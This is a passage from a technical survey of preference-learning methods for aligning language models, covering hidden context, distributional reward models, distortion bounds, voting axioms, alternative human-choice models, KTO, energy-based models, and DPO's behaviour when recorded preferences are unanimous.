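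Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this problem more generally. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. A response y has utility u(y, z) in context z, and the annotator always picks the response with the higher utility, except that ties are broken at random with equal probability. Noise in people's choices counts as hidden context too. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly drawn pairs and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response.

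The ranking by average win rate therefore carries over. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the average win rate of y equals the average, over contexts, of y's percentile among all responses in that context. Unlike average welfare, which adds up people's utilities, the pooled reward thus adds up their rankings.

One example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant gain far more from hearing about it than the others lose. Mentioning the grant therefore gives higher average utility, even though answers that leave it out have a higher average win rate.

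The rankings by average win rate and by average utility agree if each response's utility varies around its average in the same way, independently of the other responses. The Pell Grant answer does not meet this condition because opinions vary far more about it than about the alternatives.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also built an artificial test with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility is its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the annotators value it at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. The average utility still equals the number, so response 1 is the best. But its average win rate is only 0.55, compared with 0.90 for a response just below 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the win rates.

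### Why single comparisons cannot reveal the groups

No dataset, however large, is enough to recover the groups if each annotator makes one comparison and the records do not identify the annotators, because the data then depend only on the pooled preference probabilities. In the 60/40 example, A wins 52.8% of comparisons, the same rate as in a population where everyone scores A 0.11 above B. Replacing B with A would raise average welfare by 0.11 in that population and lower it by 2.8 in the divided one, but nobody could tell from the comparisons which population produced them.

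Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, every deterministic method fails to recover the order of average utilities for at least one population. Halpern and colleagues note that this problem disappears only if choice probabilities rise linearly with utility gaps, because averaging over people would then preserve the gaps.

Collecting several answers from each person can distinguish a population that is indifferent between A and B from one that is divided. Suppose the divided population has half its members scoring A four points higher than B and half scoring it four points lower. People choose A in 50% of comparisons in both populations. If each person judged the pair twice, with independent noise, the indifferent people would give the same answer twice 50% of the time and the divided people 96% of the time. In practice people may remember their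 earlier answer, so it is better to ask each person about different pairs and record which answers came from the same person.

Halpern and colleagues survey several results of this kind. In models where utilities are linear in known features, two comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of types under mild conditions. Having people choose the best of three responses also works in a related model, and how long people take to answer gives some information about how strongly they feel. The two-comparison results show that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) goes too far in saying that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

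Extra answers from an annotator help only if the training method takes into account that they came from the same person. The standard reward-model loss adds up comparisons one by one, so it is the same with or without annotators' identities. In offline alignment, those identities have to be recorded before training, because no later method can restore them.

### Learning a distribution of scores

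Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of utilities for each response instead of one number. In one version the distribution is normal, with a mean m(y) and a standard deviation s(y), and the predicted chance that y beats y' is

Φ((m(y) − m(y')) / √(s(y)² + s(y')²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version puts probabilities on a fixed grid of utility values. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices in both cases. The spread is meant to represent disagreement between contexts, so unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty it need not shrink as the data grow.

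They tested the method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the response pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model was not given the criterion for each pair. In the version that represents utility as a normal distribution, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in utility when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% with only harmlessness labels, and 53% with both. The lower figure for both shows that the method detected the conflict between the criteria.

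They then gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
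| Grid distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Grid distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the cautious method in the last row, which judges each reply by the first percentile of its utility distribution, nearly the worst case. Without that step, the distributional model chose harmful replies more often than the single score did. Under this rule, a low utility in the most critical context is almost enough to reject a reply, which makes sense for dangerous answers but much less for matters of taste.

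The method also has the identification problem. Its formula treats the utilities of the two responses as independent draws, although one person judges both. If two responses each win half of their comparisons with each other, any spread fits the data equally well as long as the means are equal. The estimated spread therefore depends partly on other comparisons and on the assumed form of the distribution.

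### How much welfare pooling can cost

Even if the best response cannot be identified, a method might reliably find one that is nearly as good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far methods fall short. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user picks x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). The number η is the same for all users and determines how closely their choices follow utility. (Gölz and colleagues write β for η, but here β is the strength of the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the method's own policy, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data.

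The main bound comes from replacing the logistic curve with straight lines. For a utility gap d, the chance of picking the better response exceeds one half by at least s·d, where s = σ(η) − 1/2, and by at most (η/4)·d. Averaging over users gives

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4)·U(x) − s·U(y),

where U is average utility. If x wins at least half its comparisons with y, the left side is zero or positive, so U(y) is at most K = η/(4s) times U(x). For large η, K is about η/2. If users pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is 4.6 and K is 2.34.

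Nash-style methods look for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average, so the inequality applies to them directly and their distortion is at most K. RLHF picks the response with the highest average win rate. That response may lose to the best response in a direct comparison, so the proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice and gives an upper bound of K², which is 5.5 at η = 4.6. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting.

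| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At most K²; at least about η for large η | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash-style methods | K | K |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | K | K |

No method can guarantee less than K from one comparison per user. To see why, suppose η = 4.6 and about 19% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The special response then has an average utility of 0.19 and every other response 0.08, a ratio of 2.3. But every pooled win rate is 50%, so the data give no clue as to which response is special, and with many responses a guess will almost always be wrong. Even if users provide several comparisons, the same bound applies to any rule, including RLHF and Nash-style methods, that gives little probability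 to a response that loses a majority vote against every alternative.

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. With η still at 4.6, suppose 96% of users value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. A's average utility is 0.21 and B's is 0.04, and A beats B in 70% of direct comparisons. But if 99% of the sampled responses are C, A and B are compared almost entirely with C. B wins 4.9% of its comparisons with C and A wins 4.6%, so B gets a higher fitted score than A.

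This mistake is harmless if the policy can choose C, the best of the three. But if the reference policy splits its probability between A and B and almost never writes C, a KL limit of log 2 lets the policy move nearly all its probability to B but not to C. RLHF moves it to B, and the average utility is then about a fifth of what A would have given. At η = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough to cause the same reversal if A and B are rare enough in the data, and A then gives 500 times the average utility of B.

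The example depends on a large difference between μ and π_ref, which offline training on another model's responses can create. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when μ and π_ref are the same. They also prove that its distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

These bounds favour Nash-style methods only in the worst case. In the 60/40 example, suppose the majority values A at 0.2 and B at 0, the minority values A at 0 and B at 1, and η = 10. A still wins 52.8% of comparisons, so without a KL limit a Nash-style method chooses A, just as RLHF does. The average utility of A is 0.12, compared with 0.40 for B. The ratio between them is 3.3, within the guaranteed limit of 5 at η = 10. This ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale, because adding the same amount to every utility brings the ratio closer to 1.

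### Voting axioms and restricted reward models

Social choice theory offers another test, which does not require measuring welfare. The test is whether a rule satisfies axioms, which are properties a fair rule ought to have. Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers y to y', y gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to match the majority preference on every pair whenever those preferences form a consistent ranking.

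If each response's score can be set independently, the Bradley-Terry fit satisfies unanimity. When everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response does at least as well against every opponent, so it has a higher average win rate and gets a higher score. The fit can still violate majority consistency, for example when a narrow majority prefers A to B but B has a higher average win rate.

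Unanimity can also fail when the reward model has a restricted form. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies voters and reward models that score responses by a weighted sum of features. The voters may be people, or principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The following example is adapted from one in the paper.

Three responses, A, B and C, each have two features, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of the votes come from people who add the two features, so they rank A first and C last. The other third come from people who dislike the first feature and ignore the second, so they rank the responses in reverse. Each pair has the same two-to-one majority, so the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are equally spaced. A weighted sum of the features gives equally spaced scores only if the second feature has a weight of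 zero, and the fitted reward is 0.47 times the first feature.

A fourth response, D, lies at (−0.1, 0.2) and rarely appears in the data. Both groups prefer D to C because D's features add up to more than zero and its first feature is lower, but the reward model scores D at −0.05 and C at 0. The large differences between A, B and C dominate the loss, and the unanimous preference for D over C has too little influence to change the weights.

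More flexible models do not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of any fixed width of at least two with suitably bounded parameters, some set of voters and responses leads to a violation. These existence results do not measure how often real reward models overrule a unanimous preference.

Changing the data can help in an idealised case. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the differences between the feature vectors of compared responses. If these differences have equal lengths and point uniformly in all directions, the best linear reward satisfies unanimity even for pairs outside the data, provided that at least two voters differ. With such data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector and its angle to the voter's own. If the reward contradicted a direction that everyone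 prefers, tilting its weight vector towards that direction without changing its length would lower every voter's loss.

The result can fail when the differences have unequal lengths, and majority consistency fails even with uniform data. Dong and colleagues credit this work with a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss that enforces both axioms, but the work's theorem concerns the distribution of comparisons and covers only unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest research on reweighting. With a fixed dataset, a developer can rescale the differences or reweight the pairs, but cannot add missing directions.

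Others have proposed losses that use reweighting in the strict sense. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, describe a 2025 proposal by Xiao and colleagues to weight the loss by which response the majority prefers. This loss satisfies both axioms, but only when scores are unrestricted. Halpern and colleagues present another loss, by Procaccia and colleagues, that protects against near-duplicates. It weights each response by the share of the response space that is closer to it than to any other response, so ten paraphrases of one answer together count about as much as the answer alone. The result therefore depends on how one measures the distance between two texts.

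Nasipuri and colleagues accept that a linear reward may be unable to satisfy the axioms, and they penalise it for each violation. On a dataset that records individual annotators' choices, their method produced 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

### The case for pooling anyway

A developer who releases one model for everyone needs a way to settle disagreements, and every rule for doing so has drawbacks. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings can always respect unanimity, rank each pair without regard to the other options, and avoid making one person a dictator. The unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit violates the second condition, so adding copies of C can reverse the order of A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may also gain by lying, for example by marking a strong rival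 of their favourite as worse than a weak response. But every non-dictatorial rule that picks a single winner from three or more options can be manipulated in some cases.

Pooling can also be defended because its weak response to extreme preferences limits the power of people who have, or claim to have, very strong ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme part of a population could be dangerous. Even majority consistency is debatable. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that when two groups hold opposing views, this criterion requires the reward to switch completely from one view to the other as a group's share passes 50%, whereas a compromise may be preferable.

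This defence justifies having some aggregation rule, but not the particular one that the standard logistic loss produces. Rules differ in whether they guarantee broad acceptability, majority support or protection of minorities, and choosing among these is a decision about values. Developers who use the standard loss make that choice without having to state it.

A single model also doesn't have to treat everyone alike. In the 60/40 example, giving A to the majority and B to the minority raises average welfare by 1.2 compared with giving everyone B. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that uses a user's known group memberships. A user can belong to several groups, but the developer must name the groups in advance.

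With one comparison per user, the policy achieves the bound K within every group at once, relative to the best fixed policy for that group. The data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

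Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a Nash-style method that ignored groups. The guarantee also holds for comparisons drawn uniformly before training, so a fixed dataset could in principle be enough. However, this requires more data than letting the current policy help choose the pairs. With 20 possible responses, the bound on the data needed is 10 times larger.

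Group labels help only if they are related to what people want. Brodkey and colleagues show that K remains the best possible guarantee when the labels are unrelated to what people want. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised answers may narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold.

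## What the size of a reward means, and other models of human choice

A reward gap measures how consistently people choose one response over another, which may differ from how much the choice matters. Suppose two answers to a medical question are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake, and annotators choose the correctly spelled one 99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap is log 99, or about 4.6. Two other answers differ only in the dose they recommend, and one dose is dangerous. The error is hard to spot, so annotators choose the safe answer only 60% of the time, and the gap is log 1.5, or about 0.4.

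Maximising expected reward treats these gaps as amounts of value. If a policy makes both errors in every answer and the gaps are additive, correcting the spelling in one answer out of ten raises the average reward by 0.46, while correcting the dose in every answer raises it by only 0.41. A well-spelled dangerous answer scores 4.2 points higher than a misspelled safe one. At β = 1, the odds of the policy giving the dangerous answer rather than the safe one are 66 times the odds under the reference policy.

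Consistency does measure value when all responses are equally hard to judge. In one model, an annotator perceives each response's true value plus a random error, and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Differences in score are then differences in value, measured in units of the error's spread. But if errors are larger in some comparisons than in others, a point of reward represents a larger difference in value where the errors are larger.

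Large gaps are also hard to measure. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that small changes in near-certain preferences can greatly change the model's predictions for other pairs. Suppose B beats C 98% of the time. If A beats C 98.01% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats B about half the time. If A beats C 99.99% of the time, it predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time. Telling these two cases apart takes many comparisons of A with C, and most datasets have only one.

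### Close comparisons and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, allows some comparisons to be harder to judge than others. In this model,

log-odds of choosing y over y' = b + a·Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would find after full deliberation. The attention a ≥ 0 determines how much of that difference affects the choice, and b is a default habit, such as favouring the first answer or a familiar format. (Xing writes β for attention, but here β is the strength of the KL penalty.)

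The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of acquiring information. If information costs κ per unit, the best strategy is to choose each option with probability proportional to

(how often one chooses it overall) × exp(value/κ).

This has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, with the person's habits in place of π_ref and the cost of information, κ, in place of β. Attention is then 1/κ, so it falls as κ rises. Xing uses the theory as motivation but does not derive the general formula from it, because b must also cover effects such as the order of the answers.

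A comparison can be hard because the two responses are close in value, or because an important difference is hidden. In the dose example, the 60% preference could come from a difference of 0.4 with attention 1, or from a difference of 10 with attention 0.04. The Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 0.4 in both cases. Equal attention across comparisons would only rescale the rewards, but uneven attention can produce log-odds that cannot be fitted by giving each response a single score. In one of Xing's examples, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the majority prefers the better response in every pair. The fit still ranks B above A, because annotators notice B's advantage over C much more easily than A's advantage over C.

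More comparisons of the same kind cannot separate reward, attention and habit without further restrictions. For any proposed rewards and levels of attention, setting the default habit b to the observed log-odds minus a·Δ reproduces the data exactly. Even with every default habit fixed at zero, any rewards that agree with the majority on every compared pair fit perfectly if attention can vary from pair to pair. A larger network does not supply the missing restrictions, and a Bayesian prior separates the three only by assumption.

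Low attention increases the number of labels needed, even when its level is known and there are no default habits. Suppose the better of two responses wins 60% of comparisons, and we want to identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's bound requires at least 20 independent labels. If attention were ten times lower, the bound would be about 1,970, because the number of labels grows with the inverse square of attention.

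Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no score can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated Bradley-Terry data. An excess this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But Xing acknowledges that pooling votes across prompts and people can produce the same pattern. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, as the theory suggests, but absent for mathematical prompts, which can also be hard to check.

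Response times could provide some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore help identify close comparisons when the difference is visible. They may not help with a dangerous dose, since an annotator who never notices the error has no reason to slow down.

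### Judging decisions by their regret

Another approach changes which quantity people are assumed to compare. In robotics and games, annotators often compare short segments of behaviour, and the usual model gives each segment the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, they define

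regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)),

where V*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s onwards. The probability of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and a robot starts five steps from its goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people prefer each one 50% of the time. The regret is 0 for the first segment and 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that people prefer the first 98% of the time.

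The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. When outcomes are partly random, it also assumes that people care more about the quality of a decision than about luck, so they would not prefer buying a lottery ticket just because it won. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences that follow this model are enough to identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. In a grid-world driving task, the regret model predicted human choices better than summed rewards did and led to better policies.

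Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned the regret model into a training method that needs no reward model. The regret of an action is minus its advantage, A*(s, a). If the objective includes a bonus for randomness with strength α, then A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s), where π* is the optimal policy. The policy can therefore stand for the regrets. Let S(π) be the sum of the log-probabilities that π gives to a segment's actions, with later steps counting less. The loss for each comparison is

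−log σ(α·S₊(π) − α·S₋(π)),

where the signs mark the preferred and rejected segments. With unlimited data from the regret model, minimising this loss recovers the optimal policy. With a fixed dataset, many policies can minimise it, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by giving less weight to the rejected segment, which rewards policies for staying close to the recorded behaviour.

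With one comparison for every two segments, the method beat an offline method with a learned reward on five of six simulated robot tasks. However, Hejna and colleagues generated the preference labels from estimated regrets, so the labels fitted the method's assumption. With human preferences, the method scored 109 on a simulated hopping task, compared with 89 for the same baseline, but 48 on a walking task, where the baseline scored 72. They suggest that the person who labelled the walking task followed a fixed rule unrelated to regret.

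The regret model makes no difference for ordinary chatbot comparisons. Two complete responses to the same prompt start in the same state and end the episode, and adding a token to a text has a predictable result. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the value of the shared starting state cancels, leaving only the difference in total reward. Hejna and colleagues likewise derive DPO as the special case with one action per segment and a shared starting state. Regret could matter for unfinished responses or parts of a conversation, but it does not widen the gap for the dangerous dose.

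### Learning from approval and disapproval

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace comparisons between responses with labels that mark each response as desirable or undesirable, such as a user's thumbs up or down. The method draws on prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. People become less sensitive to further changes as they move away from that point, and usually feel losses more strongly than gains.

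KTO measures a response by its log-ratio r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and uses the divergence z₀ = KL(π‖π_ref) as the reference point. Its value is

λ_D·σ(β(r − z₀)) if the response is desirable, and
λ_U·σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable.

Training maximises the average value. The weights λ_D and λ_U control how much gains and losses count, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Subtracting z₀ means that raising the probability of good responses adds little value if the policy moves away from π_ref just as much overall. Estimating z₀ exactly would require new samples from the policy, so KTO approximates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

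The psychological evidence for this formula is indirect. Kahneman and Tversky studied gambles for money, whereas r measures a change in a model's probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues also replaced the original value curve with the logistic function because it was easier to optimise. The curve's shape still matters in practice, since replacing the logistic function with a straight line reduced accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%.

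KTO also treats the strength of a preference differently. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A to B, and each comparison becomes one desirable and one undesirable label. If λ_D = λ_U = 1, the total value for the pair is

1 + (2p − 1)·[σ(β(r_A − z₀)) − σ(β(r_B − z₀))].

The share p appears only in the factor 2p − 1, so the best policy for this pair alone is the same whether A wins 51% or 99% of comparisons. By contrast, if 60% prefer A but the reference policy produces B twice as often, the optimal DPO policy at β = 1 still produces B 57% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's update favours A in such cases. However, when prompts compete for a network's limited capacity, 2p − 1 acts as a weight. It is 0.98 for the spelling mistake and 0.20 for the dangerous dose, so the trivial mistake still counts about five times as much.

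Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one response from each pair, so it did not need both to outperform DPO. However, KTO ignores examples that are very hard for the policy, because its value curve is largely flat. This protects it from mislabelled data but can prevent it from learning difficult distinctions.

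DPO has done better than KTO in other experiments. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with each method and compared its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. After adjustment for length, the model won 12.6% of the time with KTO and 17.4% with DPO. The two teams used different tests and settings, so KTO's main established advantage is that it can use unpaired labels.

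### Ratings and distributions of quality

Like the grid model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a distribution over a finite scale. The probability that y beats y' is

Σ_s P(y has rating s)·P(y' has a rating below s).

The two ratings are again drawn independently. If each response is equally likely to get a 1 or a 2, each beats the other 25% of the time, and they tie 50% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model is the continuous version in which all ratings follow Gumbel distributions of the same shape. A rating distribution can instead have two peaks when annotators disagree. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) lets a neural network determine the shape of the reward distribution.

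Comparisons still don't determine how far apart the ratings are. The formula depends only on which rating is higher, so renaming the levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 100 would leave every predicted preference unchanged. But it would change the average rating, and could change which response has the highest average. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives the scale some meaning by adding labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad, and training the model to put its ratings in the corresponding range.

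Without these labels, its 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.5% on three tests of reward models, and with them it averaged 68.9%. A 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model averaged 64.3%, but it did better on the test based on human votes, scoring 68.3% against 63.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model without quality labels. The two models differ in size and started from different language models, so the results do not isolate the effect of the rating formula.

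### Choosing the best of all responses

Hong and colleagues' alternative models the chance that people would rate a response as the best of all possible responses:

p(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y')),

where the sum runs over every possible text. They call this an energy-based model, a term from physics for probabilities that depend exponentially on a score. As in DPO, the policy's scaled log-ratio to π_ref takes the place of r.

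The ideal fit is provably unique and gives the policy that maximises the true reward under the KL penalty. Bradley-Terry fits lack this guarantee when some responses are not linked to the others by any chain of comparisons.

The comparison is uneven because the uniqueness proof assumes access to the full distribution of people's favourite responses, and that only finitely many responses could be the favourite. If Bradley-Terry data included comparisons between all of these responses and no preference was certain, the Bradley-Terry fit would also be unique. With a small dataset, uniqueness may not be desirable, because if a prompt has only one recorded winner, the exact energy-based fit gives that response all the probability.

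In practice, Hong and colleagues use an approximation. For each prompt, they contrast the winner with the recorded loser and with several responses to other prompts:

−log[exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l) + Σ exp(r_other))].

Without the last sum, this is the DPO loss. The additional term lowers the probability of irrelevant text, which ordinary comparisons barely constrain.

With two irrelevant responses per comparison, the energy-based method won 19.2% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo, against 17.4% for DPO. In theory, more of these responses should improve the approximation, but raising the number to six reduced the win rate to 16.6%. Adding a constant margin, so that winning responses had to lead by more, raised DPO's win rate to 22.3% and the energy-based method's to 23.0%. The irrelevant responses may therefore be useful, but there is only weak evidence that they help by modelling human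 choice better. Hong and colleagues also accept that the Bradley-Terry model works adequately for training ordinary reward models.

### When the order of responses is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that training often needs only the correct order of responses, which makes the size of a reward matter less. A learned reward can then be any increasing function of the true reward, since both rank all responses the same way. They assume that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the gap in true reward between two responses is larger, but not that this relationship is logistic.

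This allows a simpler training method. Each recorded winner is labelled 1 and each loser 0, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and a single response. Its log-odds of a win serve as the reward. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ, the classifier estimates each response's average win rate, so it ranks responses in the same order as an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit. It therefore makes the same mistake in Xing's example, ranking B first because B's advantage over C is easier to see. That example violates Sun and colleagues' assumption, because annotators are less accurate on the pair with the largest true gap than on a pair with a smaller one.

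Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models, using other reward models to simulate annotators. They evaluated the classifier and the Bradley-Terry model by generating 500 responses to each prompt and selecting the one with the highest reward. The classifier generally did better, especially with noisy labels, but did worse when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

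Selecting the best of n samples depends only on the order of their rewards, but the optimal RLHF policy, proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), also depends on the gaps between rewards. The table uses the earlier example, in which the reference policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 10%, 30% and 60%. All four sets of scores rank the responses in the same order.

| Scores for A, B and C | Best of four samples | RLHF policy at β = 1 |
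|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 1.1, 0 | 34%, 53%, 13% | 37.5%, 37.5%, 25% |
| 7.2, 6.1, 5 | 34%, 53%, 13% | 37.5%, 37.5%, 25% |
| 4.4, 2.2, 0 | 34%, 53%, 13% | 71%, 24%, 5% |
| 1.2, 1.1, 0 | 34%, 53%, 13% | 18%, 49%, 33% |

Adding 5 to every score leaves the policy unchanged. Doubling the scores changes the policy, but doubling β as well would undo the effect. In the last row, A's lead over B is much smaller, and B becomes by far the most likely response. No choice of β can undo this, because changing β scales both gaps between scores equally, and one would need to be stretched more than the other. Hong and colleagues prove that, at a fixed β, two rewards give the same optimal policy only if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

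Sun and colleagues' argument therefore holds for selecting among samples, and for RLHF in the limit where β approaches zero and the policy always picks the top response. It does not show that a classifier's scores can replace Bradley-Terry scores in RLHF with a KL penalty, and their experiments did not test this.

Developers can also ask annotators how much better the winner is. Hong and colleagues describe a version of DPO that requires a larger lead when the difference in quality is larger. This would help if annotators notice a difference but choose consistently for trivial reasons, though not with the dangerous dose, because annotators who miss the error cannot report how serious it is. For such cases, Xing suggests studying whether more time, better access to information or help from AI makes people's comparisons more informative.

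## What happens when the recorded preferences are certain

The difference between two responses' Bradley-Terry scores equals the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, so it has no upper limit. If everyone who compares the two picks the same one, the observed win rate is 100%, the log-odds are infinite, and no finite scores fit. Azar and colleagues showed that the KL penalty then stops keeping the policy close to the reference policy, and they proposed a different objective to restore this effect.

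### An objective without a reward

Let Ψ be any function that never decreases as its argument rises. Azar and colleagues consider the objective

maximise E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where π produces y and μ produces its opponent y'. The function Ψ determines how much a given win rate is worth. For a fixed prompt, let g(y) be the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) over opponents. The objective is then the RLHF objective with g in place of r, so its solution has the same form:

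π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(g(y)/β).

Now let Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds of y over y' are r(y) − r(y'), so

g(y) = r(y) − E[r(y')].

The last term is the same for every y, so it does not affect the policy, and the optimum is the one that RLHF and DPO share. Both methods therefore maximise average log-odds against μ when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise, DPO's optimum can differ from the policy that maximises average log-odds.

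Log-odds rise steeply as a win rate approaches 100%. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%.

### Why β stops mattering

Suppose A wins every recorded comparison with B. If A's score exceeds B's by d, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 1. This is negative for every finite d, so increasing the gap always lowers the loss. As d goes to infinity, the probability that the optimal policy gives B falls to zero, whatever the value of β.

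The KL penalty cannot prevent this because it is finite and the reward gap is infinite. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, a policy that always writes A has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from it. The penalty is then 0.69β, which is finite for any β.

In DPO, the gap d equals β·h_π(A, B), where

h_π(y, y') = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y')).

The loss therefore keeps falling as h_π grows. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that β can change how quickly training approaches the extreme solution, but not the solution itself.

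Recorded preferences are often unanimous even though true preferences rarely are. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, five independent labels will all agree 33% of the time, and three will all agree 52% of the time. When a dataset has only one label per pair, every observed win rate is 0% or 100%. Some labels are also certain by design. In the heuristic pairs for OLMo 3, the larger model's response is always labelled the winner, so repeating the labelling would produce no disagreement.

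The same problem affects responses that never win, which DPO pushes towards zero probability. Azar and colleagues expect these to be more common than responses that beat all others, because a small dataset will contain many responses that appear in only one comparison. If each prompt has one labelled pair, half of the recorded responses have never won.

Fisch and colleagues analysed the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability freely. DPO's loss then approaches its minimum as the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero, as long as every preferred response keeps some probability. That probability may be very small, so a policy can nearly minimise the loss while almost always producing responses that are absent from the data.

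Actual training stops before this limit, and a network's shared parameters link its behaviour on different texts. The result therefore describes the limit of minimising the DPO loss rather than the behaviour of a typical trained model. But a language model usually has far more parameters than its dataset has comparisons, so developers cannot rely on limited capacity to prevent the problem.

### How an underfitted reward model helps

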